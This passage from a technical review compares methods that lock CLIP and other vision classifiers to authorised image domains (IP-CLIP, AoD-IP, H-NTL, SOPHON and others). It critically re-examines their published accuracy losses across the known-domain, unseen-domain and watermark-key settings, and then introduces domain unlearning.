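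Training with labelled unauthorised images left CUTI-Domain with 15.9% unauthorised accuracy and reduced its authorised accuracy from 85.1% to 13.3%. The network had largely stopped working in both domains. An attacker would not get a useful sketch classifier from it, but this is weak evidence of resistance because the training settings may simply not have suited the network.

SOPHON's result is the most surprising. The defence was designed to resist attacks using labelled unauthorised images, yet its accuracy recovered to 72.9%, the highest of the five and above the unlocked network's 65.7%. In the original experiments, Deng and colleagues found that fine-tuning a protected model took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more.

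The difference may come partly from the amount of training. NTLBench allowed at most 50 epochs per lock, and the survey notes that SOPHON needs an extremely high number. SOPHON was already the weakest lock before further training, at 24.8%, which also suggests that its training was incomplete. The survey adds that even extensive training may not protect against kinds of fine-tuning that the simulation left out.

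These tests show that low residual accuracy is poor evidence that a lock will last, but none of them used CLIP, so they don't show how quickly a locked CLIP model would recover.

### How fair the re-runs are

The main alternative explanation for the large losses on CLIP is that the methods suited the model poorly and nobody had a strong reason to adapt them better. The group that ran the comparison also designed four of the seven methods in it (CUTI-Domain, CUPI-Domain, IP-CLIP and AoD-IP). Wang and colleagues don't list the settings they used when they rebuilt each method for CLIP.

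The original results partly support this explanation. At full resolution, H-NTL reduced a VGG-19 network's accuracy on Office-Home product images from 86.0% to 84.9%, with clip art unauthorised. On CLIP, its mean loss with product images authorised was 22.1 points. However, the CLIP task was harder because the lock had about twice as much accuracy to remove. Unlocked CLIP scored 73.3% on clip art, while the unlocked VGG-19 scored only 35.5%.

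Deng and colleagues report that a classifier protected with SOPHON reached 96.2% accuracy in its original domain. The authorised loss in that test was at most 3.8 points, since the unprotected model could not have scored above 100%, compared with mean losses of 6.55 and 8.84 points on the two larger CLIP benchmarks.

There are also reasons to expect both defences to do poorly on CLIP. H-NTL's locked model copies a helper network, so it tends to inherit the helper's mistakes. If the helper learned to classify from a few thousand benchmark images, it could easily be less accurate than CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, and copying it would make CLIP worse. A weight of λ_t = 1 might also be too high for CLIP. SOPHON was designed for restricted tasks that can have different classes from the original task. On these benchmarks, both domains have the same classes, so the model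 has to recognise a dog in a photograph, for example, while resisting learning to recognise one in a sketch. The re-runs don't test any of these possibilities.

NTLBench is a useful check because two of the survey's three authors also worked on H-NTL. NTLBench tried five values of each method's settings and kept the best. H-NTL still lost 15.2 points of authorised accuracy on Office-Home and 12.3 on DomainNet, and SOPHON lost 20.4 on Office-Home. Large losses on harder datasets are therefore not limited to CLIP or to rival researchers' versions of H-NTL.

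The rule for choosing the best settings may have contributed to these losses. It gave equal weight to a point of authorised accuracy and a point of unauthorised accuracy, so settings that lost 15 points of authorised accuracy would still rank higher if they lowered unauthorised accuracy by 16. An owner with paying customers would probably not make that trade.

NTLBench also shows that a method's results depend heavily on who runs it. CUPI-Domain lost 0.75 points of authorised accuracy on Office-Home when its designers ran it on CLIP, but 54.7 points in NTLBench, where authorised accuracy fell from 66.4% to 11.6%. Each group found a much smaller authorised loss for its own method than for the other group's. This difference could arise without deliberate favouritism, because people know best how to tune what they built. The survey also named a competitor's method, CUTI-Domain, as the best overall.

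H-NTL's tendency to lose authorised accuracy on datasets with many classes is fairly well supported, since both groups found it on different networks. The exact figures of 19.38 and 22.20 points are much less reliable as estimates of what a well-tuned version would lose on CLIP. H-NTL's near-total failure on Mini-DomainNet with a watermark key is another sign that this version was fragile. SOPHON's figures are even weaker evidence, because both sets of re-runs may have undertrained it and the CLIP comparison left out the test it was designed to pass.

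## Learned prompts on a frozen CLIP: IP-CLIP and AoD-IP

IP-CLIP and AoD-IP were designed for CLIP, unlike the five earlier locks, and come from the group that ran the 2026 comparison. Both methods freeze CLIP's image and text encoders and put the lock in the learned prompts. In the known-domain setting, their mean losses in authorised accuracy are the smallest of the seven methods, at less than half a percentage point on all three benchmarks.

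### How IP-CLIP builds a prompt from the picture

Ordinary prompt tuning learns one set of vectors and uses it for every picture. That makes a lock difficult to build. CLIP tends to give a sketched dog and a photographed dog similar image vectors, so a "dog" sentence that no longer matches the sketch will probably match the photograph less well too. IP-CLIP, which Wang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, gets round this by making a different prompt for each picture:

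1. The frozen image encoder turns the picture into features.
2. A small trainable network, the projector, takes the means and standard deviations of those features and turns them into a **domain token**, a vector that stands in the prompt where a word would. As in CUTI-Domain, the means and deviations represent style.
3. The projector also produces **image tokens**, which carry information about the picture's content.
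4. The frozen text encoder reads these tokens together with each class name and produces one text vector per class.
5. CLIP then chooses a class by its usual cosine-similarity rule.

To see how this can lock a model, suppose a sketched dog has a similarity of 0.30 with the "dog" sentence and 0.22 with the "cat" sentence. Training cannot change the image vector, because the encoder is frozen, but it can change the sentences that go with a sketch-like domain token. The similarities could then become 0.19 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat", so the model answers "cat". A photograph produces a different domain token, so its sentences can stay the same.

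IP-CLIP also has a style-enhancement branch with two feature banks, one for authorised features and one for unauthorised features. The branch combines a picture's features with stored features from its own domain to produce "self-enhanced" features, and with stored features from the other domain to produce "cross-domain" features. This trains the projector on more mixtures of style and content than the training pictures alone provide.

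For an authorised picture, the classification terms in the loss raise the probability of the true class, which pulls the matching sentence's vector towards the image vector. The terms lower that probability when the picture is unauthorised. The style branch is meant to strengthen this second effect, so that unauthorised pictures are still misclassified when their features resemble authorised ones.

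### How AoD-IP adds a key

An IP-CLIP lock is fixed once training ends. If a customer who bought a model for product photographs later wants to use it on drawings, the owner has to train a new lock. AoD-IP (the name is short for authorize-on-demand) adds a **credential token**, which works like a key for one domain. Its prompt has three parts:

- The image token and the domain token come from the picture itself, through two small trainable projectors.
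- The credential token comes from a third one, the encryption projector, which computes it from image features of the authorised domain.

The owner gives the customer the credential but keeps the encryption projector. At test time, the model should classify a picture only if the credential matches the picture's domain. For example, it should reject a sketch submitted with a credential for photographs. If the credential is missing, the prompt is incomplete and the model stops.

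Wang and colleagues add an "unauthorised" class so that AoD-IP can reject inputs. On Office-31, which has 31 object classes, the model therefore chooses among 32 answers.

Training uses authorised pictures, unauthorised pictures and copies of the authorised pictures with small, random changes of style. The paper calls these copies an extended domain, and they represent domains that the training data do not contain. Wang and colleagues kept the changes small because they reasoned that a model which can tell a photograph from a slightly altered one can easily detect larger differences. Training pairs all three groups with the authorised domain's credential, so the unauthorised and altered pictures simulate someone using that credential on the wrong data.

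In simplified notation, AoD-IP minimises

$$\lambda\,\text{CE}(p_a, y_a) - \lambda\,\text{CE}(p_a, U) + \text{CE}(p_u, U) + \text{CE}(p_e, U) - \text{KL}(t_a \,\|\, t_e)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and U is the "unauthorised" answer. The subscripts a, u and e stand for authorised, unauthorised and extended pictures. The model's predicted probabilities are p, the true class is y and the text vectors are t.

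- The first term pulls authorised pictures towards their true classes.
- The second pushes authorised pictures away from "unauthorised".
- The third and fourth pull unauthorised and altered pictures towards "unauthorised".
- The last pushes the text vectors for altered pictures away from those for authorised ones.

AoD-IP does not need a cap like NTL's, because it gives unauthorised images a definite target and their part of the loss shrinks as the lock improves. Two terms in the loss are still subtracted, but neither rewards the model for misclassifying unauthorised images.

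The weight λ on authorised classification was 0.1 in the main experiments, a tenth of the weight on rejection. Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.01 to 1 in one task, with clip art authorised and paintings unauthorised. Accuracy on paintings stayed between 11.8% and 13.0% at all six settings, and accuracy on clip art was between 82.8% and 84.1% at five of them. At λ = 1, the reported clip art accuracy was 93.6%, which is 8.5 points above the unlocked baseline and looks like a misprint. In this task at least, changing λ hardly affected the trade-off.

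### Switching domains without retraining

When a customer wants to use a new domain, the owner passes features from that domain through the encryption projector and sends the customer the resulting credential, without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues call these credentials "plug-and-play domain keys" on their conference poster.

They tested switching with the remaining domains in each benchmark. For example, one model was trained with Amazon authorised and DSLR unauthorised. With a Webcam credential, it scored 97.5% on Webcam images and 0.0% on DSLR images. Across Office-Home, switched models averaged 85.6% on their new domains, compared with 85.8% for an unlocked CLIP tuned on the test domain and 82.7% for one tuned on a different domain.

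The second comparison is surprising because a switched model beats an unlocked model in the same position by nearly three points, even though, according to the paper's description, it has had no training on its new domain. The loss also has no term rewarding the model for accepting a new domain with its own credential, since it trains the model to classify altered pictures only as "unauthorised". The credential may carry enough information about the new domain to replace most of the tuning, but no experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

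In the known-domain tests, Wang and colleagues report accuracy with each credential on the domain that training treated as unauthorised. They do not report whether an Art credential also works on Product pictures when the model was trained with clip art as the unauthorised domain, which a firm selling separate credentials to separate customers would need to know.

### Results in the known-domain setting

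The table gives the means from the 2026 comparison. The residual accuracies are averages over the individual pairs.

| Benchmark | Method | Authorised loss (points) | Unauthorised drop (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | IP-CLIP | 0.00 | 83.12 | 5.5% |
| Office-31 | AoD-IP | 0.00 | 88.25 | 0.3% |
| Office-Home | IP-CLIP | 0.20 | 64.98 | 17.7% |
| Office-Home | AoD-IP | 0.13 | 74.57 | 8.1% |
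| Mini-DomainNet | IP-CLIP | 0.33 | 65.48 | 17.7% |
| Mini-DomainNet | AoD-IP | 0.26 | 69.80 | 13.4% |

IP-CLIP's mean of 0.33 for Mini-DomainNet omits the Sketch row, as do the means for the other older methods. Including that row raises IP-CLIP's mean to 0.38. AoD-IP's mean includes the Sketch row.

IP-CLIP's main advantage over CUPI-Domain is that it loses less authorised accuracy. The two locks are about equally strong, with remaining unauthorised accuracies within two points of each other on every benchmark, though CUPI-Domain's unauthorised drop on Office-31 is slightly larger. AoD-IP also loses little authorised accuracy and reduces unauthorised accuracy much further, especially on Office-Home, where it cuts the remaining unauthorised accuracy by more than half.

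### Rejecting a picture and failing to recognise it

AoD-IP's residual accuracy on Office-31 is 0.3%, about a tenth of chance level. The model can score that low because it can answer "unauthorised", which counts as wrong for every picture. A score of 0% can therefore mean that the model rejected every picture, whether or not it could have named the object.

Judging by the published scores, the locked models seem to keep much of their ability to recognise unauthorised pictures. Wang and colleagues report R_u, the accuracy of the accept-or-reject decision on unauthorised pictures. On Office-Home, R_u averages 90.6%, so the models let through about 9.4% of unauthorised pictures. On average, they classify 8.15% of all unauthorised pictures correctly. A picture can count as correct only if the model let it through, so about 87% of the pictures let through received the right class. The same calculation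 for Mini-DomainNet gives about 93%. For comparison, unlocked CLIP tuned on another domain classifies about 83% of all pictures correctly on each benchmark.

When AoD-IP fails to reject an unauthorised picture, it usually classifies the object correctly. This doesn't prove that it could classify the rejected pictures, since the accepted ones may be unusually easy or unusually similar to the authorised domain. A simple, direct test would be to remove the "unauthorised" answer, take the highest score among the real classes, and measure accuracy again. Wang and colleagues don't report this test. If accuracy returned to 70% or 80%, anyone able to read the model's full list of scores could undo the lock without any training.

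IP-CLIP has no "unauthorised" output, so it can fail only by predicting a wrong class, whereas AoD-IP can output "unauthorised". Their unauthorised accuracies on Office-Home (17.7% for IP-CLIP and 8.1% for AoD-IP) therefore measure somewhat different things, and some of AoD-IP's advantage may come from this extra output.

### The legality scores and false rejections

AoD-IP's output has two parts, a class and a "legality-aware" signal that marks the picture as authorised or not. They are two readings of a single prediction. The signal is 0 if "unauthorised" has the highest score and 1 if any real class does. Wang and colleagues introduce three scores, R_a, R_e and R_u, which they define only as the accuracy of this signal. The natural reading is:

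- **R_a** is the share of authorised pictures that the model accepts.
- **R_e** is the share of pictures from a switched-on domain that it accepts with that domain's credential.
- **R_u** is the share of unauthorised pictures that it rejects.

Under the definition of R_a, the score can never be lower than accuracy on the same pictures, because a rejected picture cannot count as correct. The paper's tables are consistent with this in all 30 known-domain tasks. R_e is likewise never lower than the average accuracy on the switched-on domains, but the tables do not rule out that it measures the share of pictures from those domains rejected when the credential is wrong.

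R_u must be an average over several credentials. In the Office-Home task with real-world photographs authorised and art unauthorised, the model classified 24.3% of the art correctly with its original credential. It must have accepted at least that much of the art, so R_u for that credential could be at most 75.7%, but the paper reports 88.7%. That figure is possible only if it also covers the Clipart and Product credentials, with which the model classified just 3.3% and 4.0% of the art correctly. R_u can therefore be high even when the lock is weak on the domain the customer bought.

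R_a, the share of authorised images that the model accepts, matters most to paying customers. It averages 99.4% on Office-31, 95.3% on Office-Home and 92.2% on Mini-DomainNet, so the model wrongly rejects nearly 8% of authorised images on Mini-DomainNet. Authorised accuracy there falls by only 0.26 points, a surprisingly small loss that the baseline's results on the same domains explain.

Of 1,000 authorised pictures from Mini-DomainNet, the unlocked baseline would classify about 845 correctly and 155 wrongly. AoD-IP, averaged over the models trained with each domain authorised, would classify 844 correctly, reject 78 and give a wrong class to 78. The number of correct answers hardly changes, while the number of wrong ones falls by about half. The simplest explanation is that AoD-IP mainly rejects pictures that the baseline would have got wrong.

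Whether this leaves the customer better or worse off depends on the use. A rejection warns the customer that there is no answer, whereas a wrong class looks like any other result, but both count equally towards authorised loss. A shop sorting product photographs could send the rejected ones to a person. But Wang and colleagues describe mismatched inputs as triggering security alerts, so a customer who had paid for the domain would set off an alert with about one picture in thirteen. In a system that has to act on every picture, such as a car, a missing answer might be as bad as a wrong one.

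Training with slightly altered pictures teaches the model to reject authorised photographs after a small change in style. The model may therefore also reject some of a customer's own photographs, which will vary in lighting, contrast and camera. The benchmark test pictures come from the same collections as the training pictures, so R_a gives little indication of how well AoD-IP would work with a customer's new camera.

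### Where the zero loss comes from

AoD-IP's authorised loss of 0.00 on Office-31 is an average in which gains cancel losses. The unlocked baseline scored 94.4% on Webcam images. AoD-IP's accuracy there comes from four runs:

| Training task | How Webcam became authorised | Webcam accuracy | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam authorised, Amazon unauthorised | In training | 93.1% | 1.3 |
| Webcam authorised, DSLR unauthorised | In training | 92.6% | 1.8 |
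| Amazon authorised, DSLR unauthorised | By switching | 97.5% | −3.1 |
| DSLR authorised, Amazon unauthorised | By switching | 94.3% | 0.1 |

The mean is 377.5 / 4 = 94.4%, which equals the baseline after rounding. Both models that trained with Webcam authorised lost accuracy, by 1.55 points on average. The run that brings the mean back up came from a model that trained on Amazon images and switched to Webcam later. A customer who bought a model trained with Webcam authorised would have got one of the two that lost accuracy.

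Webcam is the worst case on this benchmark. For DSLR, the models trained with that domain authorised beat the baseline by 0.75 points. The next table separates the two kinds of run on all three benchmarks, with a minus sign for a gain.

| Benchmark | Published authorised loss | Authorised in training | Authorised by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | 0.00 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
| Office-Home | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
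| Mini-DomainNet | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Averaging therefore does not hide a large typical loss. On the two bigger benchmarks, the models' accuracy on the domains they had trained for was slightly higher than the published figures. When only the runs authorised in training are counted, AoD-IP still beats IP-CLIP, which cannot switch domains, on those two benchmarks, but IP-CLIP leads by 0.35 points on Office-31.

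Single runs vary much more than the means. Accuracy on Mini-DomainNet sketches fell to 75.9% in one switched run, 4.8 points below the baseline, and accuracy on paintings rose to 86.4% in another, 5.0 points above it. Some of this is probably sampling error from small test sets. But an owner releases only one model, which could lose several points even when the average loss over many models is a quarter of a point.

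IP-CLIP's losses of 0.00 in authorised accuracy for Amazon, DSLR and Webcam are harder to examine. It also has a separate model for each unauthorised domain, but the published tables give only one authorised accuracy per domain and no scores for individual runs. Gains and losses could be cancelling out here too.

### Whether freezing the encoders protects authorised accuracy

There is a good argument that freezing CLIP's encoders should help protect authorised accuracy. When a lock changes the feature extractor, as NTL does, training it to fail on sketches can also weaken the features that distinguish a photographed dog from a photographed cat. With frozen encoders, every photograph keeps the image vector it had before locking. The lock can still reduce accuracy on photographs by changing the vectors of the class sentences, but it cannot damage the image features. Small projectors also have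 fewer trainable values than a whole encoder, which limits how much training on a few thousand pictures can change what CLIP originally learned.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. IP-CLIP and AoD-IP have the smallest mean losses, but they also differ from the other methods in their prompts, tokens and loss terms. Wang and colleagues don't say whether their CLIP versions of the rival methods kept the encoders frozen. If they did, freezing can't explain the smaller mean losses.

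In an ablation on Mini-DomainNet in the IP-CLIP supplement, Wang and colleagues found that authorised accuracy fell by 2.35 points without the projector, 0.41 with it, and 0.33 with the style branch as well. All three versions used frozen encoders. Freezing alone was evidently not enough to keep the loss small, since the version without the projector lost about as much as CUTI-Domain and more than CUPI-Domain. Adding the projector, which gives each picture its own prompt, brought nearly all of the improvement. This fits the idea that a lock does less damage when it can adjust the prompts for sketches separately from those for photographs.

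No version in that test had trainable encoders, so the test cannot show how much worse the loss would have been without freezing. AoD-IP's only ablation varies the weight λ. To measure the effect of freezing, one would train the same projectors with the same training objective, with and without frozen encoders, and compare authorised accuracy at equal residual accuracy.

The baseline may also explain part of the result. A prompt that adapts to each picture could classify better than an ordinary learned prompt even without a lock. The AoD-IP paper does not specify whether the unlocked baseline included the projectors. If it did not, the projectors might add a point of authorised accuracy while the lock removes one, and the published loss would be zero. The same problem arose with H-NTL, where copying the helper network's scores improved accuracy before any locking. An unlocked model with identical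 projectors would be a fairer baseline.

Freezing also weakens security, because the image encoder's vector for a sketched dog still contains everything CLIP needs to recognise the dog. Someone with a copy of the model could discard the learned tokens, type "A photo of a dog." for each class and use CLIP as OpenAI released it. The owner would then have protected only whatever accuracy the learned prompts add, not CLIP's original ability to classify sketches. This is an easier version of the attack that NTL was meant to prevent, since the attacker can replace the final classifier by typing a list of class names instead of retraining it. The AoD-IP paper treats credential theft, reverse engineering and replay attacks as separate problems and does not test them.

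## Locking against domains absent from training

IP-CLIP and AoD-IP reduced authorised accuracy by less than half a point in tests where the owner had pictures from the domain to be excluded. An owner who sells a classifier for photographs cannot collect every other kind of picture a customer might try. In the unseen-domain and watermark-key settings, where training pictures come from a single domain, locking reduces authorised accuracy considerably more.

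### Altered copies in place of other domains

The unseen-domain setting dates from the NTL paper, in which Wang and colleagues generated substitutes for the missing domains. They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. The generated images differed from the authorised domain by varying amounts, and NTL treated them all as unauthorised. For CUPI-Domain, Wang and colleagues combined similar generated images with style transfer, adding random noise to vary the styles.

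On digits, CUPI-Domain worked nearly as well when trained with these substitutes as with real unauthorised data. With the substitutes, it lost 0.41 points of authorised accuracy and reduced unauthorised accuracy by 55.10 points.

IP-CLIP uses a simpler procedure, which needs no image generator:

1. Take an authorised picture and pick an alteration at random from a list of 14.
2. Apply it, then pick and apply another, until the copy has had a set number of alterations.
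3. Add the copy to the unauthorised training set.
4. Do the same for every authorised picture, then train IP-CLIP with its usual objective.

Seven of the alterations change brightness, contrast or colour, and five rotate, slant or shift the picture. One changes sharpness, and one, called Identity, leaves the picture unchanged.

A photograph of a mug is still a photograph of a mug after any of these alterations, such as darkening or tilting. The method therefore works only if a network that learns to fail on altered photographs also fails on drawings and other pictures that look much less like photographs.

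One of the alterations, identity, leaves the picture unchanged. If a copy gets only this alteration, the model is trained both to classify the picture correctly and to misclassify it. This would happen to about one copy in 14 with one alteration per copy, and to about one in 196 with two. Wang and colleagues don't say how many alterations they used per copy.

### How well the altered copies worked

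The table gives the mean results on CLIP from the IP-CLIP paper. The residual accuracies are averages over the individual pairs of domains.

| Benchmark | Method | Authorised loss (points) | Unauthorised drop (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | NTL | 2.47 | 37.37 | 51.2% |
| Office-31 | CUTI-Domain | 1.87 | 37.85 | 50.7% |
| Office-31 | IP-CLIP | 0.90 | 61.32 | 27.3% |
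| Office-Home | NTL | 2.55 | 10.11 | 72.6% |
| Office-Home | CUTI-Domain | 2.73 | 8.91 | 73.8% |
| Office-Home | IP-CLIP | 2.50 | 21.31 | 61.4% |
| Mini-DomainNet | NTL | 4.23 | 6.16 | 77.0% |
| Mini-DomainNet | CUTI-Domain | 3.30 | 6.18 | 77.0% |
| Mini-DomainNet | IP-CLIP | 3.07 | 9.48 | 73.7% |

The Mini-DomainNet losses again leave out the Sketch row. Including it changes IP-CLIP's mean loss from 3.07 to 3.15 points.

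IP-CLIP has the best mean results of the three methods on every benchmark, but on the two larger ones it hardly works as a lock. Its model for Mini-DomainNet still classified 73.7% of unauthorised pictures correctly, compared with 83.2% for unlocked CLIP. For five of the eight authorised domains on those two benchmarks, the locked model was more accurate on at least one unauthorised domain than on the authorised one.

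The trade-off also became much worse. On Office-Home, IP-CLIP's ratio of unauthorised accuracy removed to authorised accuracy lost was about 325 in the known-domain setting, but less than nine when the domains were absent from training.

IP-CLIP's lead may not come entirely from its prompts. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the CLIP versions of NTL and CUTI-Domain trained on the same altered copies as IP-CLIP or on generated pictures, so the methods may have had different substitutes for the missing domains.

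The results with Office-Home's artistic images authorised show how poor the trade can be.

| Test domain | Unlocked CLIP | IP-CLIP | NTL on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art (authorised) | 85.5% | 79.5% | 81.8% |
| Clipart | 68.0% | 52.5% | 64.5% |
| Product | 89.8% | 87.8% | 88.3% |
| Real-World | 88.5% | 69.8% | 85.0% |

IP-CLIP lowers authorised accuracy from 85.5% to 79.5%, a loss of 6.0 points for the owner's paying customers. It lowers unauthorised accuracy by 15.5, 2.0 and 18.7 points, a mean of 12.07 points. Anyone could still use the model on product images with 87.8% accuracy.

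With Art authorised, NTL lowered accuracy by 3.70 points on Art and by an average of only 2.83 points elsewhere, so it harmed authorised users more than unauthorised ones and was worse than no lock. CUTI-Domain had the same problem, lowering accuracy by 4.20 points on Art and 3.40 elsewhere. NTL also harmed authorised users more when Mini-DomainNet's clip art was the authorised domain.

Office-31 has a much better average, but it too includes a weak result. With DSLR authorised, IP-CLIP lowered accuracy on Amazon images from 83.8% to 23.3%, but accuracy on Webcam images only fell from 98.8% to 64.3%. IP-CLIP had reduced Webcam accuracy to 6.3% when training included Webcam images. The lock was far stronger with Webcam authorised and DSLR unauthorised, where accuracy on DSLR images was just 10.0%.

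These results could mean that the models never learned to fail on the altered copies, or that they did learn this but the failure did not extend to real clip art and paintings. Accuracy on the altered copies would show which, but Wang and colleagues report accuracy only on the real domains. The digit results suggest that training on altered or generated pictures can be enough when the domains differ in fairly simple ways, such as colour and background.

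### A watermark as the key

For the watermark-key setting, where a mark on the picture works like a password, Wang and colleagues trained IP-CLIP with these pictures:

- **Authorised:** pictures from the chosen domain with the watermark.
- **Unauthorised:** the same pictures without the watermark, and altered copies of them both with and without it.

The marked copies are meant to stop the model from accepting a picture just because it carries the watermark. In testing, authorised accuracy is accuracy on marked pictures from the chosen domain. Unauthorised accuracy is an average over unmarked pictures from that domain and from all the others.

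The papers report these accuracies but not the authorised loss. Calculating that loss requires an unlocked model's accuracy on marked pictures as a baseline. Wang and colleagues measured this in the IP-CLIP paper's ownership test, where they ran unlocked CLIP on pictures from every domain with a watermark patch added. Subtracting a locked model's accuracy from that baseline gives the following losses.

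| Domain with watermark | Unlocked CLIP | IP-CLIP's loss (points) | AoD-IP's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0% | 17.0 | 11.9 |
| DSLR | 97.5% | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| Webcam | 95.0% | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Art | 83.5% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Clipart (Office-Home) | 73.8% | 16.8 | 17.3 |
| Product | 90.5% | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Real-World | 87.5% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Clipart (Mini-DomainNet) | 84.0% | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| Painting | 79.5% | 10.3 | 7.7 |
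| Real | 88.9% | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Sketch | 81.0% | 7.3 | 4.7 |

The reliability of these losses depends on how closely the watermarks match. For IP-CLIP they match closely, because the ownership test and the watermark-key test followed the same marking procedure. In the AoD-IP paper, Wang and colleagues describe only a "private watermark", which could have a different size or position. However, they repeat IP-CLIP's earlier scores unchanged in their comparison, which suggests that they regarded the two watermarks as equivalent.

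The baseline is also imprecise. On unmarked pictures, the unlocked model's score in the ownership test differed by up to 3.1 points from the baseline in the other tests. Differences of three points or less in the table therefore mean little, but the losses on Amazon images and Office-Home's clip art are much too large to explain this way.

The watermark itself reduces accuracy only slightly. Adding it to Office-Home's clip art lowered unlocked CLIP's accuracy from 74.3% to 73.8%, whereas AoD-IP scored 56.5% on the watermarked images. Most of the loss must therefore come from the locked training or from some other difference between the experiments.

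### Accepted pictures with the wrong class

AoD-IP can lose authorised accuracy in two ways, by rejecting a picture as unauthorised or by accepting it and choosing the wrong class. On Office-Home's clip art, the loss came from wrong classes. The model trained with that domain authorised had an R_a of 100.0, meaning it accepted practically every marked picture, but it classified only 56.3% of them correctly, compared with 73.8% for unlocked CLIP.

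The same holds for the other domains on the two larger benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues report R_a scores of at least 99.5. Amazon is the exception, with an R_a of 91.5, so wrongful rejections could account for up to 8.5 of the 11.9 points lost there.

The pattern was the reverse on known domains, where AoD-IP rejected more authorised pictures but lost little accuracy. A watermark makes it easy for the model to decide whether to accept a picture, but harder to recognise the object in it.

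All seven locks did badly on Office-Home's marked clip art, with accuracies between 43.0% and 58.2%. Such different methods are unlikely to have damaged the same domain independently. The cause may be something they share, such as training a model to classify a picture with a small mark and fail on the same picture without it. The baseline could also be a poor match for this experiment. Tuning an unlocked CLIP on the marked pictures, with the same data and settings, would distinguish between these explanations.

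### H-NTL's collapse

The next table compares all seven locks, using the same unlocked baseline. Unauthorised accuracy here includes unmarked pictures from the authorised domain.

| Method | Office-31: authorised loss (points) | Office-31: unauthorised accuracy | Office-Home: authorised loss (points) | Office-Home: unauthorised accuracy | Mini-DomainNet: authorised loss (points) | Mini-DomainNet: unauthorised accuracy |
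|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 10.6 | 36.4% | 10.6 | 23.7% | 9.7 | 24.0% |
| CUTI-Domain | 10.6 | 29.3% | 9.2 | 18.6% | 9.2 | 30.8% |
| CUPI-Domain | 9.3 | 25.3% | 7.7 | 15.4% | 8.2 | 20.4% |
| H-NTL | 16.9 | 15.3% | 20.9 | 2.7% | 72.0 | 0.9% |
| SOPHON | 5.0 | 10.7% | 9.7 | 8.0% | 7.9 | 10.3% |
| IP-CLIP | 10.1 | 9.6% | 7.9 | 7.0% | 8.0 | 11.2% |
| AoD-IP | 4.6 | 7.2% | 6.4 | 3.8% | 5.9 | 4.5% |

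On Mini-DomainNet, H-NTL's mean authorised accuracy was 11.38% and its unauthorised accuracy was 0.85%, close to the chance level of 0.8%. Accuracy was 7.0% on both marked paintings and marked sketches. H-NTL would be the best lock on the two larger benchmarks if judged by unauthorised accuracy alone, but on Mini-DomainNet the model is barely usable even for authorised users.

H-NTL can still reach high authorised accuracy when the images carry a watermark. On Office-31, it scored 98.4% on marked Webcam images and 96.9% on marked DSLR images, but only 26.6% on marked Amazon images. Its mean authorised accuracy falls from 74.0% with 31 classes to 63.0% with 65 and 11.4% with 126, which fits its earlier trouble with large numbers of classes. The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the three Office-31 domains share the same classes.

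Another possible cause is H-NTL's reliance on separating content from style. An authorised picture and its unauthorised counterpart have the same content and differ only in a small mark, so the helper network must learn to treat that mark as style. If it fails, the locked model gets contradictory targets for nearly identical pictures. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation, and poor tuning of H-NTL could also explain the collapse.

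On the two larger benchmarks, SOPHON's locks were much stronger with a watermark than in the known-domain setting. On Mini-DomainNet, SOPHON lost slightly less authorised accuracy than IP-CLIP and also left slightly less unauthorised accuracy.

### How far the near-zero losses carry over

Of the methods designed for CLIP, only IP-CLIP has published results in all three settings. In this comparison, residual accuracy excludes the authorised domain, and the Mini-DomainNet losses include the Sketch row.

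| Benchmark | Setting | Authorised loss (points) | Residual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-31 | Known-domain | 0.0 | 5.5% |
| Office-31 | Unseen-domain | 0.9 | 27.3% |
| Office-31 | Watermark-key | 10.1 | 11.5% |
| Office-Home | Known-domain | 0.2 | 17.7% |
| Office-Home | Unseen-domain | 2.5 | 61.4% |
| Office-Home | Watermark-key | 7.9 | 7.3% |
| Mini-DomainNet | Known-domain | 0.4 | 17.7% |
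| Mini-DomainNet | Unseen-domain | 3.2 | 73.7% |
| Mini-DomainNet | Watermark-key | 8.0 | 11.8% |

Neither the unseen-domain models nor the watermark-key models were trained on pictures from other domains, yet on Office-Home the watermark reduced residual accuracy from 61.4% to 7.3%. The watermark probably works better because the model can fail on any picture that lacks the mark, instead of having to detect that a painting differs from its authorised photographs. However, the watermark causes a larger loss of authorised accuracy, and the customer must be able to mark every picture.

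The low figure may also overstate the protection, because the CLIP results cover only unmarked pictures from the other domains, and someone who knows the watermark could paste it onto a sketch. Training includes marked, altered copies to guard against this, but altered copies were poor substitutes for real domains when there was no watermark. Accuracy on marked sketches might therefore be much higher than 7% or 12%.

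The near-zero average losses do not hold in either setting, although some individual domains kept nearly all their accuracy. IP-CLIP lost nothing in the unseen-domain setting when Office-Home's clip art was authorised, but the lock was weak, leaving 87.3% accuracy on product images. AoD-IP's result on marked real-world photographs is more encouraging, since it matched unlocked CLIP's 87.5% on them and averaged only 3.1% on unmarked pictures. AoD-IP has no published unseen-domain results, so its small known-domain losses are weak evidence of how it would perform against a domain its owner had not anticipated.

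## Making CLIP forget a domain: two unlearning experiments

The owner of a locked model chooses which domain to keep. In machine unlearning, the owner instead chooses what knowledge to remove from a trained model and keeps the rest. Researchers have mostly used unlearning to remove object classes, but two groups have tried to make CLIP forget whole domains. Both methods lowered accuracy by several points on pictures that the model was still supposed to recognise.

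### Forgetting drawings but not photographs

*Approximate Domain Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Kawamura, Goto et al., 2025) introduced the task, abbreviated ADU. Its example is a driving system that must recognise real cars but should not react to a car drawn on a roadside advertisement. If the system forgot the class "car", it would also miss real cars, so it has to forget drawings instead. Every training picture has a class label and a domain label, and the researchers choose which domains the model should retain and which it should forget.

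Retained domains correspond to a lock's authorised domain and forgotten ones to its unauthorised domains. Training includes pictures from the forgotten domains, as in the known-domain setting. The results are still not directly comparable with those for locks:

- Training used only eight labelled pictures of each class from each domain. (The paper says eight "per domain", but eight pictures could not cover Office-Home's 65 classes.)
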